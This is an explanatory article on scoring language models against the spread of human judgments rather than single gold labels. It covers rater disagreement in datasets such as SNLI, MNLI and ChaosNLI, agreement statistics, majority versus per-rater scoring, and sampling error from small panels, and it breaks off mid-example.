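# Evaluating language models against the distribution of human judgments and ranking them among human raters

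## Gold labels and the reasons human raters disagree

To evaluate a language model against the distribution of human judgments, researchers compare its answers with the spread of answers people give to a question, instead of with a single answer treated as correct. They do this for tasks on which careful people differ, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic or an act is wrong. In a related practice, researchers rank the model among the human raters and make claims such as "the model does better than 75 percent of human raters". Both practices grew out of an older and simpler method, in which every test question has one right answer and the model's score is the share it gets right.

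### How a test set gets its answers

To build a test set, researchers collect items (sentences, comments, images), fix a list of possible labels, write instructions, and pay raters, whom many papers call annotators, to choose a label for each item. The researchers then settle on one label per item, the gold label, and count the model right when it gives the same one. Developers also train models on gold labels, so they measure performance on items the model did not see in training, as Aroyo and Welty (2015) explain in *Truth Is a Lie*.

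Most of the examples below come from natural language inference, a task used in several of the main studies of disagreement. A rater reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The best-known collection, SNLI, began with captions of photographs. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a paper on training models with ambiguous labels, describes how workers read a caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. A second collection, MNLI, extended this method to fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other text. Each item in the parts of SNLI and MNLI set aside for testing has labels from five raters, and the majority label is the gold label.

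Majority voting works well when an item has a right answer. If each of five raters finds that answer 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least three of them will find it 94 percent of the time. But if there is no right answer and people in general divide 60 to 40, the vote discards the view of the 40 percent, and an item with a 3–2 vote counts the same in the test as one with a 5–0 vote. Evaluations also usually leave out items with no majority, as Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) note in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*. Many projects never held a vote, and Aroyo and Welty reported in 2015 that a single rater often saw more than 90 percent of the examples, with a small overlap set aside for measuring agreement.

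### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters choose the same label. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which Meg and Owen each label ten items 0 or 1. They match on six, so their agreement is 60 percent. But Meg chose 0 eight times and Owen chose it six times, so they would often have matched by chance.

Cohen's kappa takes the luck out. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that two raters could have achieved beyond chance:

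$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.6, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, which is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Kappa is 0.04/0.44, or about 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha instead starts from disagreement. It takes the rate at which raters actually differ, $D_o$, divides it by the rate that chance alone would produce, $D_e$, and subtracts the result from 1, which gives $1 - D_o/D_e$. Meg and Owen disagree on 0.4 of the items, and two labels drawn at random from their pooled twenty would differ with probability 0.442, so alpha is 0.095. Alpha also works with more than two raters, with missing labels, and with scales on which some disagreements are larger than others.

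The correction matters most when one label dominates. Ron Artstein, a computational linguist, describes a search of a 19,000-word text for passages about the renaming of genes, which made up about 1 percent of the text. Two raters who marked entirely different passages would still agree on 98 percent of it.

How much agreement is enough is a matter of convention. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) reports that researchers describe ranges of kappa with words like "moderate" and "substantial", but that the cut-offs are not generally accepted. A high score does not prove that the labels are right, because two observers may share a prejudice, as *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) warns. A low score is even harder to interpret, because it measures the amount of disagreement but not its cause.

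### Four sources of disagreement

**Slips of attention.** Some disagreement is error, as when a rater misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong button. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much. Four raters labelled 500 MNLI items, choosing more than one label if they wished, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each choice. At least a month later, the same raters read all the reasons, with names removed, and judged whether each made sense. In one item, the premise was that little effort was made to convert people in Asia to Christianity despite the Jesuits' presence there, and the hypothesis was that the Jesuits' presence had helped to convert them. All four raters marked a contradiction, but one also marked entailment and gave a reason that had nothing to do with Jesuits. In the second round, all four raters, including the one who wrote that reason,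 rejected it.

Overall, raters did not uphold 11 percent of their own reasons. This probably overstates how often they made mistakes, because some may have changed their minds after reading three colleagues' reasons. Mistakes also leave much of the disagreement unexplained. After the labels that raters no longer supported were removed, the items still had 1.5 different labels on average, though these items had already divided an earlier group of raters.

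**Ambiguous items.** Jiang and de Marneffe sorted 510 MNLI items by what might have caused raters to disagree. In one item, a speaker complains that a place, apparently a stadium, is too small, though about forty thousand people squeezed in on a famous night. Raters had to judge whether it follows that the place doesn't hold many people. Three of the five original raters chose entailment, two chose contradiction, and none chose neutral. Forty thousand is a lot of people in general but not so many for a stadium. Reading the item more carefully would not settle the question, because "many" has no fixed threshold and the speaker didn't give one.

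**Vague instructions.** Another of their items says that Nur Jahan, wife of the emperor Jahangir, built a building for her father, a Mughal prime minister. The hypothesis is that her husband was Mughal prime minister. The label should be contradiction if raters are meant to assume that both sentences refer to the same prime minister, and neutral if they aren't, since two men could have held the office at different times. The task's designers hadn't specified which to assume, and when 100 further raters labelled the item, 45 chose neutral, 31 contradiction and 24 entailment.

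Longer instructions make raters agree more often, but they don't necessarily improve the labels. Aroyo and Welty cite 2002 guidelines for marking relations in text, which told raters to treat geographic relations as static. Under that rule, if a sentence says Monica Lewinsky came somewhere to escape the chaos of the nation's capital, raters must label her as located in the capital. Raters who follow the rule will agree with one another, but their label will contradict one plain reading of the sentence.

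**Lasting differences of opinion.** *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gives "Is this comment toxic?" as an example of a question for which the assumption of one true answer often fails. Suppose one rater thinks a slur does harm whoever uses it, and another thinks it is harmless among friends who apply it to themselves. Both have read the comment properly, so clearer instructions would not make them agree unless they told one rater to label against their own opinion.

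A difference of this sort should last, whereas a slip should not: ask both raters again next month and each will probably give the same answer as before. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) puts the distinction into a statistical model. Rater *i*'s belief about item *j* is

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the reading that raters share and $\delta_{ij}$ is this rater's own departure from it. The label that the rater finally records also depends on a separate error, for how reliably the rater expresses the belief. With one label per rater per item, a departure and an error look exactly alike. Asking the same people twice would help to tell them apart.

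Disagreement on a real item seldom has only one of these causes. The 24 raters who chose entailment for Nur Jahan's husband are hard to defend on either reading of the instructions, so carelessness probably contributed there too. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which groups the causes under the data, the task and the raters, points out that they interact. For example, an ambiguous sentence may divide raters by the groups they belong to. Few figures exist for how much each cause contributes overall. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets that record which model answers people prefer. More than 30 percent of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. If other datasets are similar, correcting mistakes will leave most of the disagreement in place.

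### How disagreement came to count as information

Aroyo and Welty challenged the usual view that disagreement meant a badly designed task or badly trained raters. They had crowd workers read medical sentences and pick the relation between two marked terms. Every worker chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Another sentence said that when antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War, DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus. Some workers chose "treats" for this one and others chose "prevents". The spread of labels distinguished the clear sentence from the unclear one, which a single gold label for each could not have done. Aroyo and Welty also declared truth outside mathematics "entirely relative", a much larger claim than their experiments needed or could support.

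In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether hard sentences just produce more noise around a true label. They showed each of 500 premise–hypothesis pairs to 50 raters, who moved a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. If the differences were noise, the ratings for a pair should form one bell curve around the true value. To check this, they held back ten ratings per pair, fitted a single bell curve and a mixture that could use several to the rest, and compared how well each predicted the held-back ratings.

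One curve was enough for most pairs. For 20 percent, the mixture had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. Where the two models differed, the mixture generally predicted new ratings better, so the split carried over to those ratings. The test cannot show whether a second cluster came from ambiguity, the deliberately light instructions or differences of view. Missing context could also have caused disagreement, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski ran a smaller experiment in which raters saw single words, whole sentences or a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this exploratory because longer texts are also more tiring to judge.

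Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) then collected labels on a larger scale for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. Of these items, 3,113 come from SNLI and MNLI, and 1,532 come from a task in which raters pick the more likely of two explanations for how a story got from its beginning to its end. A hundred labels give a fair estimate of the human distribution, which is the share of a stated population that would choose each answer. Such an estimate is called a soft label.

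Some of the old gold labels matched the new raters' judgments poorly. SNLI's five raters had voted three to two that a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones is listening to music, which made entailment the gold label. Of the hundred new raters, 93 chose neutral; she could be listening to a podcast or to nothing. The new raters split 50–50 on another SNLI item, about whether a person gliding under a huge parachute was falling to safety.

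The new majority label differed from the gold label on 25 percent of the SNLI items and 32 percent of the MNLI items. These rates do not apply to the full collections, because Nie and colleagues chose items on which only three of the five original raters agreed. The changes they found affect roughly 4 and 5 percent of the full development sets, which have about 10,000 items each. ChaosNLI raters also made mistakes. Nie and colleagues screened them with an entry test and hidden check items, but their average accuracy on near-unanimous items levelled off at around 92 percent, so a small minority of votes on a ChaosNLI item may partly reflect carelessness.

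Plank introduced the term "human label variation", which she defines as "plausible variation in annotation", excluding errors. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold. She accepted gold labels for questions like whether an image contains a bird, but objected that researchers were using them everywhere, and that even those who had devised ways of learning from varied labels mostly still tested their models against a single label. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data annotation published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, and argue that the idea of "ground truth" still leads the field to treat disagreement as technical noise.

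A model that answers "entailment" for the woman in headphones matches SNLI's gold label but only seven people in a hundred. Whether that is a good answer depends partly on whether researchers should score it against the majority's label, each rater's label in turn, or the distribution of human labels. They also have to decide which people to compare the model's score with, since the same model may look strong beside a random crowd worker and weak beside a panel of ten.

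## Scoring against the majority or against each rater

Suppose ten people read a comment and six of them call it toxic. A model that also calls it toxic gets a full mark under majority scoring, but 0.6 of a mark under per-rater scoring, which compares the model with one rater at a time and averages the results. The two methods can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Majority scoring is still common. *Aligned Machine* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge the similarity of texts and images, counts a model right when it makes the same choice as most raters, although its raters were unanimous on only 28.8 percent of the pairs.

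### What a correct answer is worth

Imagine two posts on a forum. Ninety percent of members think the first post breaks the forum's rules, and 60 percent think the second does. Perhaps nothing settles the matter except what members think. Breaking the rules is then a question of degree, and removing the first post satisfies more people than removing the second. Under this subjective utility model, an answer is worth the share of the population that agrees with it. If $s_i(\ell)$ is the share of people who would give item *i* the label $\ell$, and $c_i$ is the model's answer, the average value of *n* answers is

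$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(c_i)$$

The objective utility model assumes instead that each post either breaks the rules or doesn't, whatever members think. If both posts break them, the 40 percent of members who disagree about the second post are wrong, because its violation is harder to recognise. Removing it is worth as much as removing the first. A model's utility is then the share of its answers that are correct, and raters' opinions matter only as evidence of which answers are correct.

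Majority scoring assumes objectivity and equanimity. Objectivity means that each item has a correct answer that doesn't depend on who is asked. Equanimity means that a mistake matters equally whether raters were nearly unanimous or nearly tied. Both assumptions plausibly hold for finding tumours in scans, since a patient with a tumour that half of radiologists would overlook needs treatment as much as one whose tumour is obvious. Usually neither holds when raters judge toxicity. For some tasks, only objectivity holds. Whether a blood pressure reading is above 130 is a fact, but calling a reading of 131 normal does less harm than calling 180 normal.

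These tests imply that researchers should score the model against each rater if the items have no correct answers apart from people's opinions. If correct answers exist, researchers should try to get them, for instance from biopsies, and score the model against those. They should substitute a panel's majority only if they can't get the correct answers, and should give close calls less weight in the score if those matter less than clear ones.

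A rule can also make a task objective. A forum might decide to remove a post whenever more than half its members would remove it, whether the share is 51 percent or 99 percent. A model can then be right or wrong about how the whole membership would vote, but a panel of three members gives only a rough estimate of that vote.

### Why one rater is enough

Under the subjective model, scoring against one randomly chosen rater per item gives an unbiased estimate of the language model's value, meaning one that is correct on average. Suppose 60 percent of people would call a comment toxic, and the language model does too. Its answer has a value of 0.6. A randomly chosen rater agrees with probability 0.6, so the expected score is also 0.6. The same holds for every item, and therefore for the whole test, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values.

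A majority vote breaks this equality because it exaggerates whichever opinion is more common. If 60 percent of people would say "toxic", a panel of three has a "toxic" majority with probability

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

With five raters, the probability that the majority favours the model's answer is 0.683, and it approaches 1 as the panel grows. Adding raters therefore makes the bias worse, because the model's expected score rises towards full marks while its answer still satisfies 60 percent of people.

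Extra raters are still useful. Researchers can score the model against each one separately and average the scores, which keeps the estimate unbiased and makes it less dependent on who labeled the item. This average is also steadier than a majority score. A hundred raters split 50–50 on ChaosNLI's item about the parachute, so one more vote would decide whether a model got full marks or nothing under majority scoring, but would move its average per-rater score by only half a percentage point.

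When raters disagree, even an ideal model scores below 100 percent against individual raters. If people divide 60 to 40 on every item, a model that gives one answer per item can agree with a random rater at most 60 percent of the time. A score of 58 percent therefore has to be compared with how well people do on the same items. For this reason, some researchers also report rater equivalence, the size of the human panel that would score as well as the model.

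Per-rater scoring, in this simple form, also does not test whether a model reproduces the spread of human answers, because the best single answer to each item is still the majority's. If 60 percent of raters call an item toxic, a model that always answers "toxic" will agree with a random rater 60 percent of the time. A model that matches the population by answering "toxic" on 60 percent of its attempts will agree only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Testing for the spread requires a measure of the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the human one.

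### How the majority can reverse a ranking

Even if both methods favour the majority's answer on every item, they can disagree about which model is better, because real models are wrong on different items and the two methods weight those items differently.

Consider a test on which 55 percent of raters say "yes" to 60 percent of the items, and 10 percent say "yes" to the other 40 percent. One crude model always answers "yes" and another always answers "no". The first agrees with a random rater 37 percent of the time:

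$$0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.37$$

The "always no" model agrees with a random rater 63 percent of the time, and the "always yes" model 37 percent. But a very large panel would have a "yes" majority on every item where 55 percent of people say "yes". Scored against that majority, "always yes" gets 60 percent and "always no" gets 40 percent, so the model that people disagree with more often scores higher.

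The reason is the size of the majorities. On the closely divided items, "yes" satisfies only 10 percent more of the population than "no" does, while on the others "no" satisfies 80 percent more than "yes". Majority scoring treats both kinds of item alike, so a narrow win on many items outweighs a large loss on fewer. Similarly, an illustration in Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* shows two examples with the same plurality label, though raters lean much more clearly towards "toxic" on one than on the other.

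In the first example, the ranking changes only with a panel of roughly ninety people or more, because smaller panels often fail to find a 55 percent majority. On other test sets, the ranking reverses with just three raters. Suppose 90 percent of people say "yes" to 35 percent of the items, and 30 percent say "yes" to the rest. "Always yes" then scores slightly higher against a random rater but lower against a panel of three, and its disadvantage grows as the panel gets larger.

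| Model scored against | First test: always yes | First test: always no | Second test: always yes | Second test: always no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random rater | 37% | 63% | 51% | 49% |
| Majority of three raters | 36% | 64% | 48% | 52% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 60% | 40% | 35% | 65% |

Nobody would deploy either of these models, but the same thing can happen with better ones. A model that does well on divisive comments and poorly on clear ones will look better under majority scoring than it does to the people affected by its decisions.

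### The case for the majority

All of this assumes that the minority on each item holds a legitimate opinion. If the minority is mistaken, the first example supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" on the 60 percent of items that raters find hard, where only 55 percent of them give it, and "no" on the other 40 percent, where 90 percent give it. "Always yes" is then right on 60 percent of items and "always no" on 40 percent, so scoring against the very large panel ranks them correctly, while scoring against the single rater reverses the order. Both methods produce the same scores as before, so researchers can't choose between them from the scores alone. They have to decide whether the 45 percent who said "no" to the hard items were wrong.

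Majority voting removes many of the mistakes raters make about matters of fact, provided that each rater makes few. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022), a study of training on unreliable labels, confirmed this on images with artificially added label errors. A more complex statistical method for estimating the true labels often removed more errors but took much longer to run.

Scoring against one rater can also make an excellent model look mediocre. Suppose a model is right on 99 percent of items, half of which are truly positive, while each rater recognises 80 percent of the positives and 70 percent of the negatives. The model will agree with a single rater on 74.5 percent of items and with the majority of five raters on 88 percent, which is still below its true accuracy but much closer to it.

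Some uses also need a single decision, such as whether a platform leaves a comment up or takes it down. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes such decisions with a cutoff, where the platform suppresses a comment if at least a certain share of people would call it toxic. The paper measures how often the model and the human population lead to the same decision. With a cutoff of one half, this amounts to scoring the model against the majority of the whole population, which is the right measure for a platform that has adopted that policy.

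But needing a single decision doesn't by itself make the majority the right standard. Per-rater scoring also evaluates single decisions, by counting how many people agree with each. The cutoff is also "a policy determination", as Guerdan and colleagues put it. A platform for children might remove any comment that at least 30 percent of people find toxic. If 40 percent found a comment toxic, the platform would remove it, but the majority-vote gold label would be "harmless". The removal would then be scored as an error even though it followed the platform's policy.

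### Slips and forced choices

Per-rater scoring has a weakness of its own. It is unbiased only if the recorded labels reflect what raters think, and some labels are slips. If a fraction *e* of raters click the wrong one of two buttons, a model whose answers truly satisfy a share *a* of people will score, on average,

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)a$$

If raters slip on 8 percent of labels, an answer that satisfies 90 percent of people scores 83.6 percent. As long as slips are equally common on all items and rarer than correct clicks, every model's score changes by the same formula and the ranking stays the same. If slips are more common on some items, such as long or tedious ones, the ranking may also be wrong.

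Requiring a single label causes a different problem for both per-rater and majority scoring. A rater may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for a comment but have to pick one. If such raters usually pick "not toxic" and the model usually picks "toxic", the model will score badly even though it and the raters would all have selected both labels if allowed.

In the later version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues used 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models to test how much this matters when researchers choose a language model to replace people in rating other models' output. The standard approach uses ratings where people had to pick one option. In the worst case, it selected a model that performed 31 percent worse than the one selected when raters could include every reasonable option. This suggests that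 changing how raters answer can matter as much as changing how researchers combine the answers.

### Objective questions without an answer key

The argument for per-rater scoring is much weaker for objective tasks, as its own mathematics shows. If correct answers exist but nobody has them, neither a single rater nor a panel gives an unbiased estimate of a model's accuracy. The majority of any panel of fallible people will sometimes be wrong, so even a perfect model will score below 100 percent. A company that requires 80 percent agreement with a panel before deploying a model therefore doesn't know how accurate the model must be to pass.

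Larger panels usually help, but they don't always. Take a test with three kinds of item:

- On 20 percent of items the answer is "yes", and 96 percent of raters know it.
- On 40 percent the answer is "no", and 90 percent know it.
- On the remaining 40 percent the answer is "yes", but only 54 percent know it.

Model A is right on 74 percent of the test and Model B on 64 percent. A is better on both kinds of "yes" item, and B is better on the "no" items. Scoring against a single rater ranks them correctly, with A at 61.52 percent and B at 61.44 percent. Scoring against the majority of three raters reverses the order, with A at 63.14 percent and B at 63.31 percent. A large enough panel would put A first again, because it would find the slim majority for "yes" on the hardest items.

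This example disproves the rule that more raters are always better, but it gives little reason to use only one. A ten-point difference in accuracy has shrunk to less than a tenth of a point, and researchers would need at least hundreds of thousands of items to detect it reliably. When there are only two kinds of item and the score is simple agreement, larger panels do give the better ordering. There is no general result yet on when a larger panel can be trusted to rank models correctly.

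A practical approach is to find the correct answers for at least a sample of the items. This is often possible for objective questions, because later evidence tends to settle them, as when a biopsy confirms a diagnosis or later reporting confirms a rumour. If even a sample cannot be checked, low agreement among raters is a rough warning that any score against them could be far from the model's true accuracy. In the example of the model that was right 99 percent of the time, Cohen's kappa between two raters would be only 0.25.

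### Weighting mistakes by the margin

A compromise is to keep the majority label but make a mistake cost more when the majority was larger. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, give each item a weight based on its votes:

$$|\Delta_i| = \left|\log \frac{\text{yes votes} + 1}{\text{no votes} + 1}\right|$$

With ten raters, a 6–4 vote gets a weight of 0.34 and a 10–0 vote a weight of 2.40, so a mistake on the unanimous item counts about seven times as much. An even split gets zero weight. The model's score, which Kang and Mussmann call normalized excess cost, is the total weight of the items it got wrong divided by the total weight of all items. A lower score is better. If all weights were equal, the score would be the ordinary error rate.

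This method is closely related to per-rater scoring. If the weight were the winning side's lead as a share of the votes (0.2 for a 6–4 vote and 1 for a unanimous one), it would rank models in the same order as per-rater agreement, because the lead is exactly how much a model's expected agreement with a random rater falls when it gives the less popular answer. In the first example above, "always yes" would have an excess cost of 84 percent and "always no" one of 16 percent. Kang and Mussmann's logarithm gives somewhat more weight to unanimous items.

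They tested the measure on several datasets, including 1.8 million online comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity. A simple model based on word frequencies had an error rate of 5.3 percent against the majority's judgment. Its excess cost, which gives less weight to mistakes on divisive comments, was only 1.8 percent, so its mistakes were mostly on comments that divided the raters. A fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, had a lower error rate, 4.7 percent, but the same excess cost to one decimal place.

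Training with the same weights brought no consistent improvement, so they have so far been useful only in evaluation. They also suit tasks where the answer can be measured but some errors matter more than others. For predicting high blood pressure, Kang and Mussmann weighted each case by its distance from the cutoff of 130. The error rate was 21.7 percent, while the excess cost was 14.8 percent.

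### Reporting results by level of agreement

Any single score depends partly on how many divisive items the test contains. A model that matches the majority on 95 percent of clear items and 55 percent of divisive ones will score 87 percent on a test where four-fifths of the items are clear, but 71 percent where only two-fifths are. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), 13 language models and three doctoral students labeled texts from 14 political science studies. The models agreed with the students more on tasks where the students agreed with one another, and disagreement was concentrated on the same texts. Clearer instructions reduced disagreement for both people and models. Researchers can show such differences by reporting results separately for items on which raters agreed and items on which they didn't.

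Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, used UPHELD, a collection of conversations by professional script writers. Language models wrote alternative next turns, and five raters compared each with the writer's own turn for content and style and judged whether it was a reasonable reply. The researchers also had a language model act as judge and checked how often it gave the raters' most common score. They divided the items into three groups, according to whether that score had two votes, three or four votes, or all five. The raters were unanimous on about a quarter of the items.

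On a five-point scale, the judge's agreement with the winning score was 0.34 when that score had two votes, 0.38 when it had three or four, and 0.63 when it was unanimous. The corresponding human figures were 0.47, 0.69 and, necessarily, 1.00. Much of the judge's poor overall performance came from items on which people also disagreed. But it also missed the winning score on more than a third of the unanimous items, which disagreement among the raters can't explain. A single average would not have shown this difference. A judge limited to yes-or-no answers reached 0.93 on unanimous items, though with only two options it would match more often by chance.

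Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, go further and change the scoring method with the level of agreement among raters. They used human answers to five questions about each of 300 posts that TikTok had removed, which concerned the 2024 state election in Saxony. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, met the conventional threshold of 0.667 on whether a post was political (0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony (0.74). For these two questions, they scored models against the majority label using F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Alpha was lower for the other three questions: whether a post was light entertainment (0.55), whether it was intolerant (0.48) and whether it encouraged reflection (0.38). For these, they ran each model five times and measured the distance between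 its share of "yes" answers and the raters' share.

The two kinds of score sometimes ranked the models differently. Among three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, an open-weight model family from 2025 that accepts images and video, the 7-billion-parameter version did worst on both of the agreed questions, with F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.40. The largest, the 72-billion-parameter version, scored 0.95 and 0.84. On intolerance, however, the 7-billion version came closest to the raters' distribution, with a mean squared error of 0.12 against 0.20 for the largest. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models often capture disagreement better than large ones. Their evidence is mixed, because the largest Qwen model was the best of its family on the other two disputed questions. It is also limited to 300 posts about one election.

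Their protocol also sorts whole questions rather than individual posts. Alpha can be low for a question even if raters agree on most posts, especially when one answer is rare, so the "disagreement" group may contain many posts on which everyone agreed. Sorting item by item, as with UPHELD, avoids this but is unreliable with few raters. If 80 percent of a population would give the same answer to an item, five randomly chosen raters will all agree about a third of the time, which puts the item in the unanimous group even though one person in five would have disagreed.

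## Estimating the human distribution from a limited number of raters

Researchers cannot ask a whole population whether a comment is toxic, so they estimate the human distribution for each item from the few people who labelled it. Some of the error comes from having too few raters, and adding more reduces it. The rest comes from how researchers ask the question and whom they ask, and adding raters may not reduce that error.

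### The error from small panels

Suppose 60 percent of a population would call a comment toxic, and five people drawn at random from that population label it. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) treats such labels as independent draws from the item's distribution. On that assumption, exactly three of the five will say "toxic" only 35 percent of the time. All five will say it 8 percent of the time, making a divisive comment look clear-cut. At most two will say it 32 percent of the time, so the majority vote will contradict the population's majority view.

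The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimated share and the true one. For a true share *p* and *n* raters it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true share is 0.6, the standard error of the estimated share is 0.22 with five raters and 0.05 with 100. Halving the standard error requires four times as many raters.

Sampling error also makes good models look bad. Take an item with three possible labels and a true distribution of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and a perfect model that predicts exactly those shares. To score the model, researchers might subtract its shares from the soft label's, square the differences and add them up. The model deserves a distance of zero. But the soft label is itself a little wrong, and the expected distance is

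$$\frac{1-\sum_k p_k^2}{n} = \frac{1-0.46}{5} = 0.108$$

| Raters per item | Standard error of a 60% share | Chance of the wrong majority | Expected squared distance of the perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 40% | 0.540 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 32% | 0.108 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.022 |
| 101 | 0.05 | 2% | 0.005 |

Sampling error adds the same 0.108 to an imperfect model's true distance. A model that predicts (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) is 0.065 away from the population but will score 0.173 on average. The better model still scores better, but anyone who takes the scores at face value will think that both models are poor. A second panel of five people would do worse than either model, with an expected distance of 0.216 from the first panel, because both panels have sampling error.

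Researchers can estimate the added amount and subtract it if each item has at least two labels. The estimate for one item is $(1-\sum_k \hat{p}_k^2)/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of labels for the item and $\hat{p}_k$ is the share of raters who chose label *k*. The estimate is unreliable for a single item but correct on average over many.

Small panels are common. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the LeWiDi competition in which the same four people rated all 500 items. With four raters, the share choosing a label can only be a multiple of 25 percent, so it can't match a population share of 60 percent. Using the same raters throughout also means that their leniency or strictness doesn't average out across items, as it tends to when different people rate each item. If three of the four happen to be lenient, every soft label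 will lean that way, and adding items won't help.

### More items or more raters

A team that can pay for 1,500 labels could label 1,500 items once or 500 items three times. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proved that to find the better of two models on a yes-or-no task, the team should normally label each item once.

Their reasoning begins with the items on which the two models differ. Give an item +1 if only the better model matches its label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 otherwise. The better model wins the test if the total is above zero. If each label is correct with probability *q*, and the better model is more accurate by a margin $\epsilon$, the average per item is

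$$(2q-1)\,\epsilon$$

Using the majority of three raters makes the labels more accurate, which multiplies this average by $1+2q(1-q)$, a factor of at most 1.5. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items increases the average relative to the random error by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, so the extra items help more than the extra accuracy. This comparison is a heuristic. The full proof covers panels of any odd size, but it requires a large enough budget. For smaller budgets, Dorner and Hardt checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracies and margins by computer, and single labels always did best.

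For a fixed total number of labels, the number per item can make a modest difference to how often the better model scores higher. Suppose one model is right on 80 percent of items and the other on 75 percent, raters are right 80 percent of the time, and all their errors are independent. With 1,500 labels in total, the better model scores higher about 97 percent of the time if each item has one label, 93 percent if each has three and 89 percent if each has five.

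*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same conclusion by simulating repeated studies from existing ratings. Studies with one rating per document gave consistently more stable rankings than studies with two ratings per document and half as many documents.

The theorem assumes that raters are right more often than wrong on every item, and that their labels are at least as accurate on items only the better model gets right as on items only the worse model gets right. The second assumption could fail if the worse model had trained on part of the test set and learned its labelling errors. Dorner and Hardt also limit their advice to cases where unlabelled items cost little and the researchers want a ranking. A team that needs to know a model's exact accuracy may still want several labels per item.

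Dorner and Hardt's proof concerns a target that is the majority view of the whole population, but their advice also holds for ranking models by squared distance from the human distribution. Sampling error adds the same amount to both models' scores, so it cancels when researchers subtract one score from the other, even with one label per item. Researchers can't tell from single labels how far either model is from the population, or which items divide people. Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels for a small sample, to find ambiguities in the task and correct the instructions before labelling at scale.

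The trade-off changes when the labels are for training a model. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added artificial errors to a collection of handwritten digits and found that relabeling old examples instead of adding new ones helped more as errors increased. A team that collects several labels per item should keep them separate. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) shows mathematically that a suitable model trained on the separate labels learns the true probabilities, while one trained on majority votes learns roughly how often each label wins the vote. For a comment that 60 percent of people call toxic, a model trained on majority votes of five raters would learn a probability closer to 68 percent.

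### What a forced choice hides

Adding raters can't recover judgments that raters had no way to express. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rater who must say whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American rater may read "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, while a Dutch rater may know it as a wartime slur. The instructions don't specify which reading to use, so both "yes" and "no" are reasonable answers.

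The 2024 paper puts every answer that is correct on at least one reasonable reading into a valid response set, and counts a model right if its answer is in the set. Scoring against one gold label therefore underestimates the model. If a model matches the gold label on 70 percent of items, and a spot check suggests that 20 percent of items have more than one correct answer, its true score could be from 70 to 90 percent. Researchers who know which items those are can narrow the range. If only 8 of the 30 points the model lost were on such items, its true score is at most 78 percent.

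This rule is lenient, and it discards the human distribution. A reading that occurs to one person in fifty counts as much as the reading everyone else has, if both are reasonable. In their 2025 paper, Guerdan and colleagues keep the proportions by asking what share of raters would accept each answer. They assume that each rater has a response set, which contains every option the rater finds reasonable, and that a forced-choice question makes the rater pick one option from the set.

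Suppose that 30 percent of raters would accept only "toxic" for a comment, 40 percent only "not toxic", and 30 percent either. If everyone in the last group clicks "not toxic" when forced to choose, the recorded shares are

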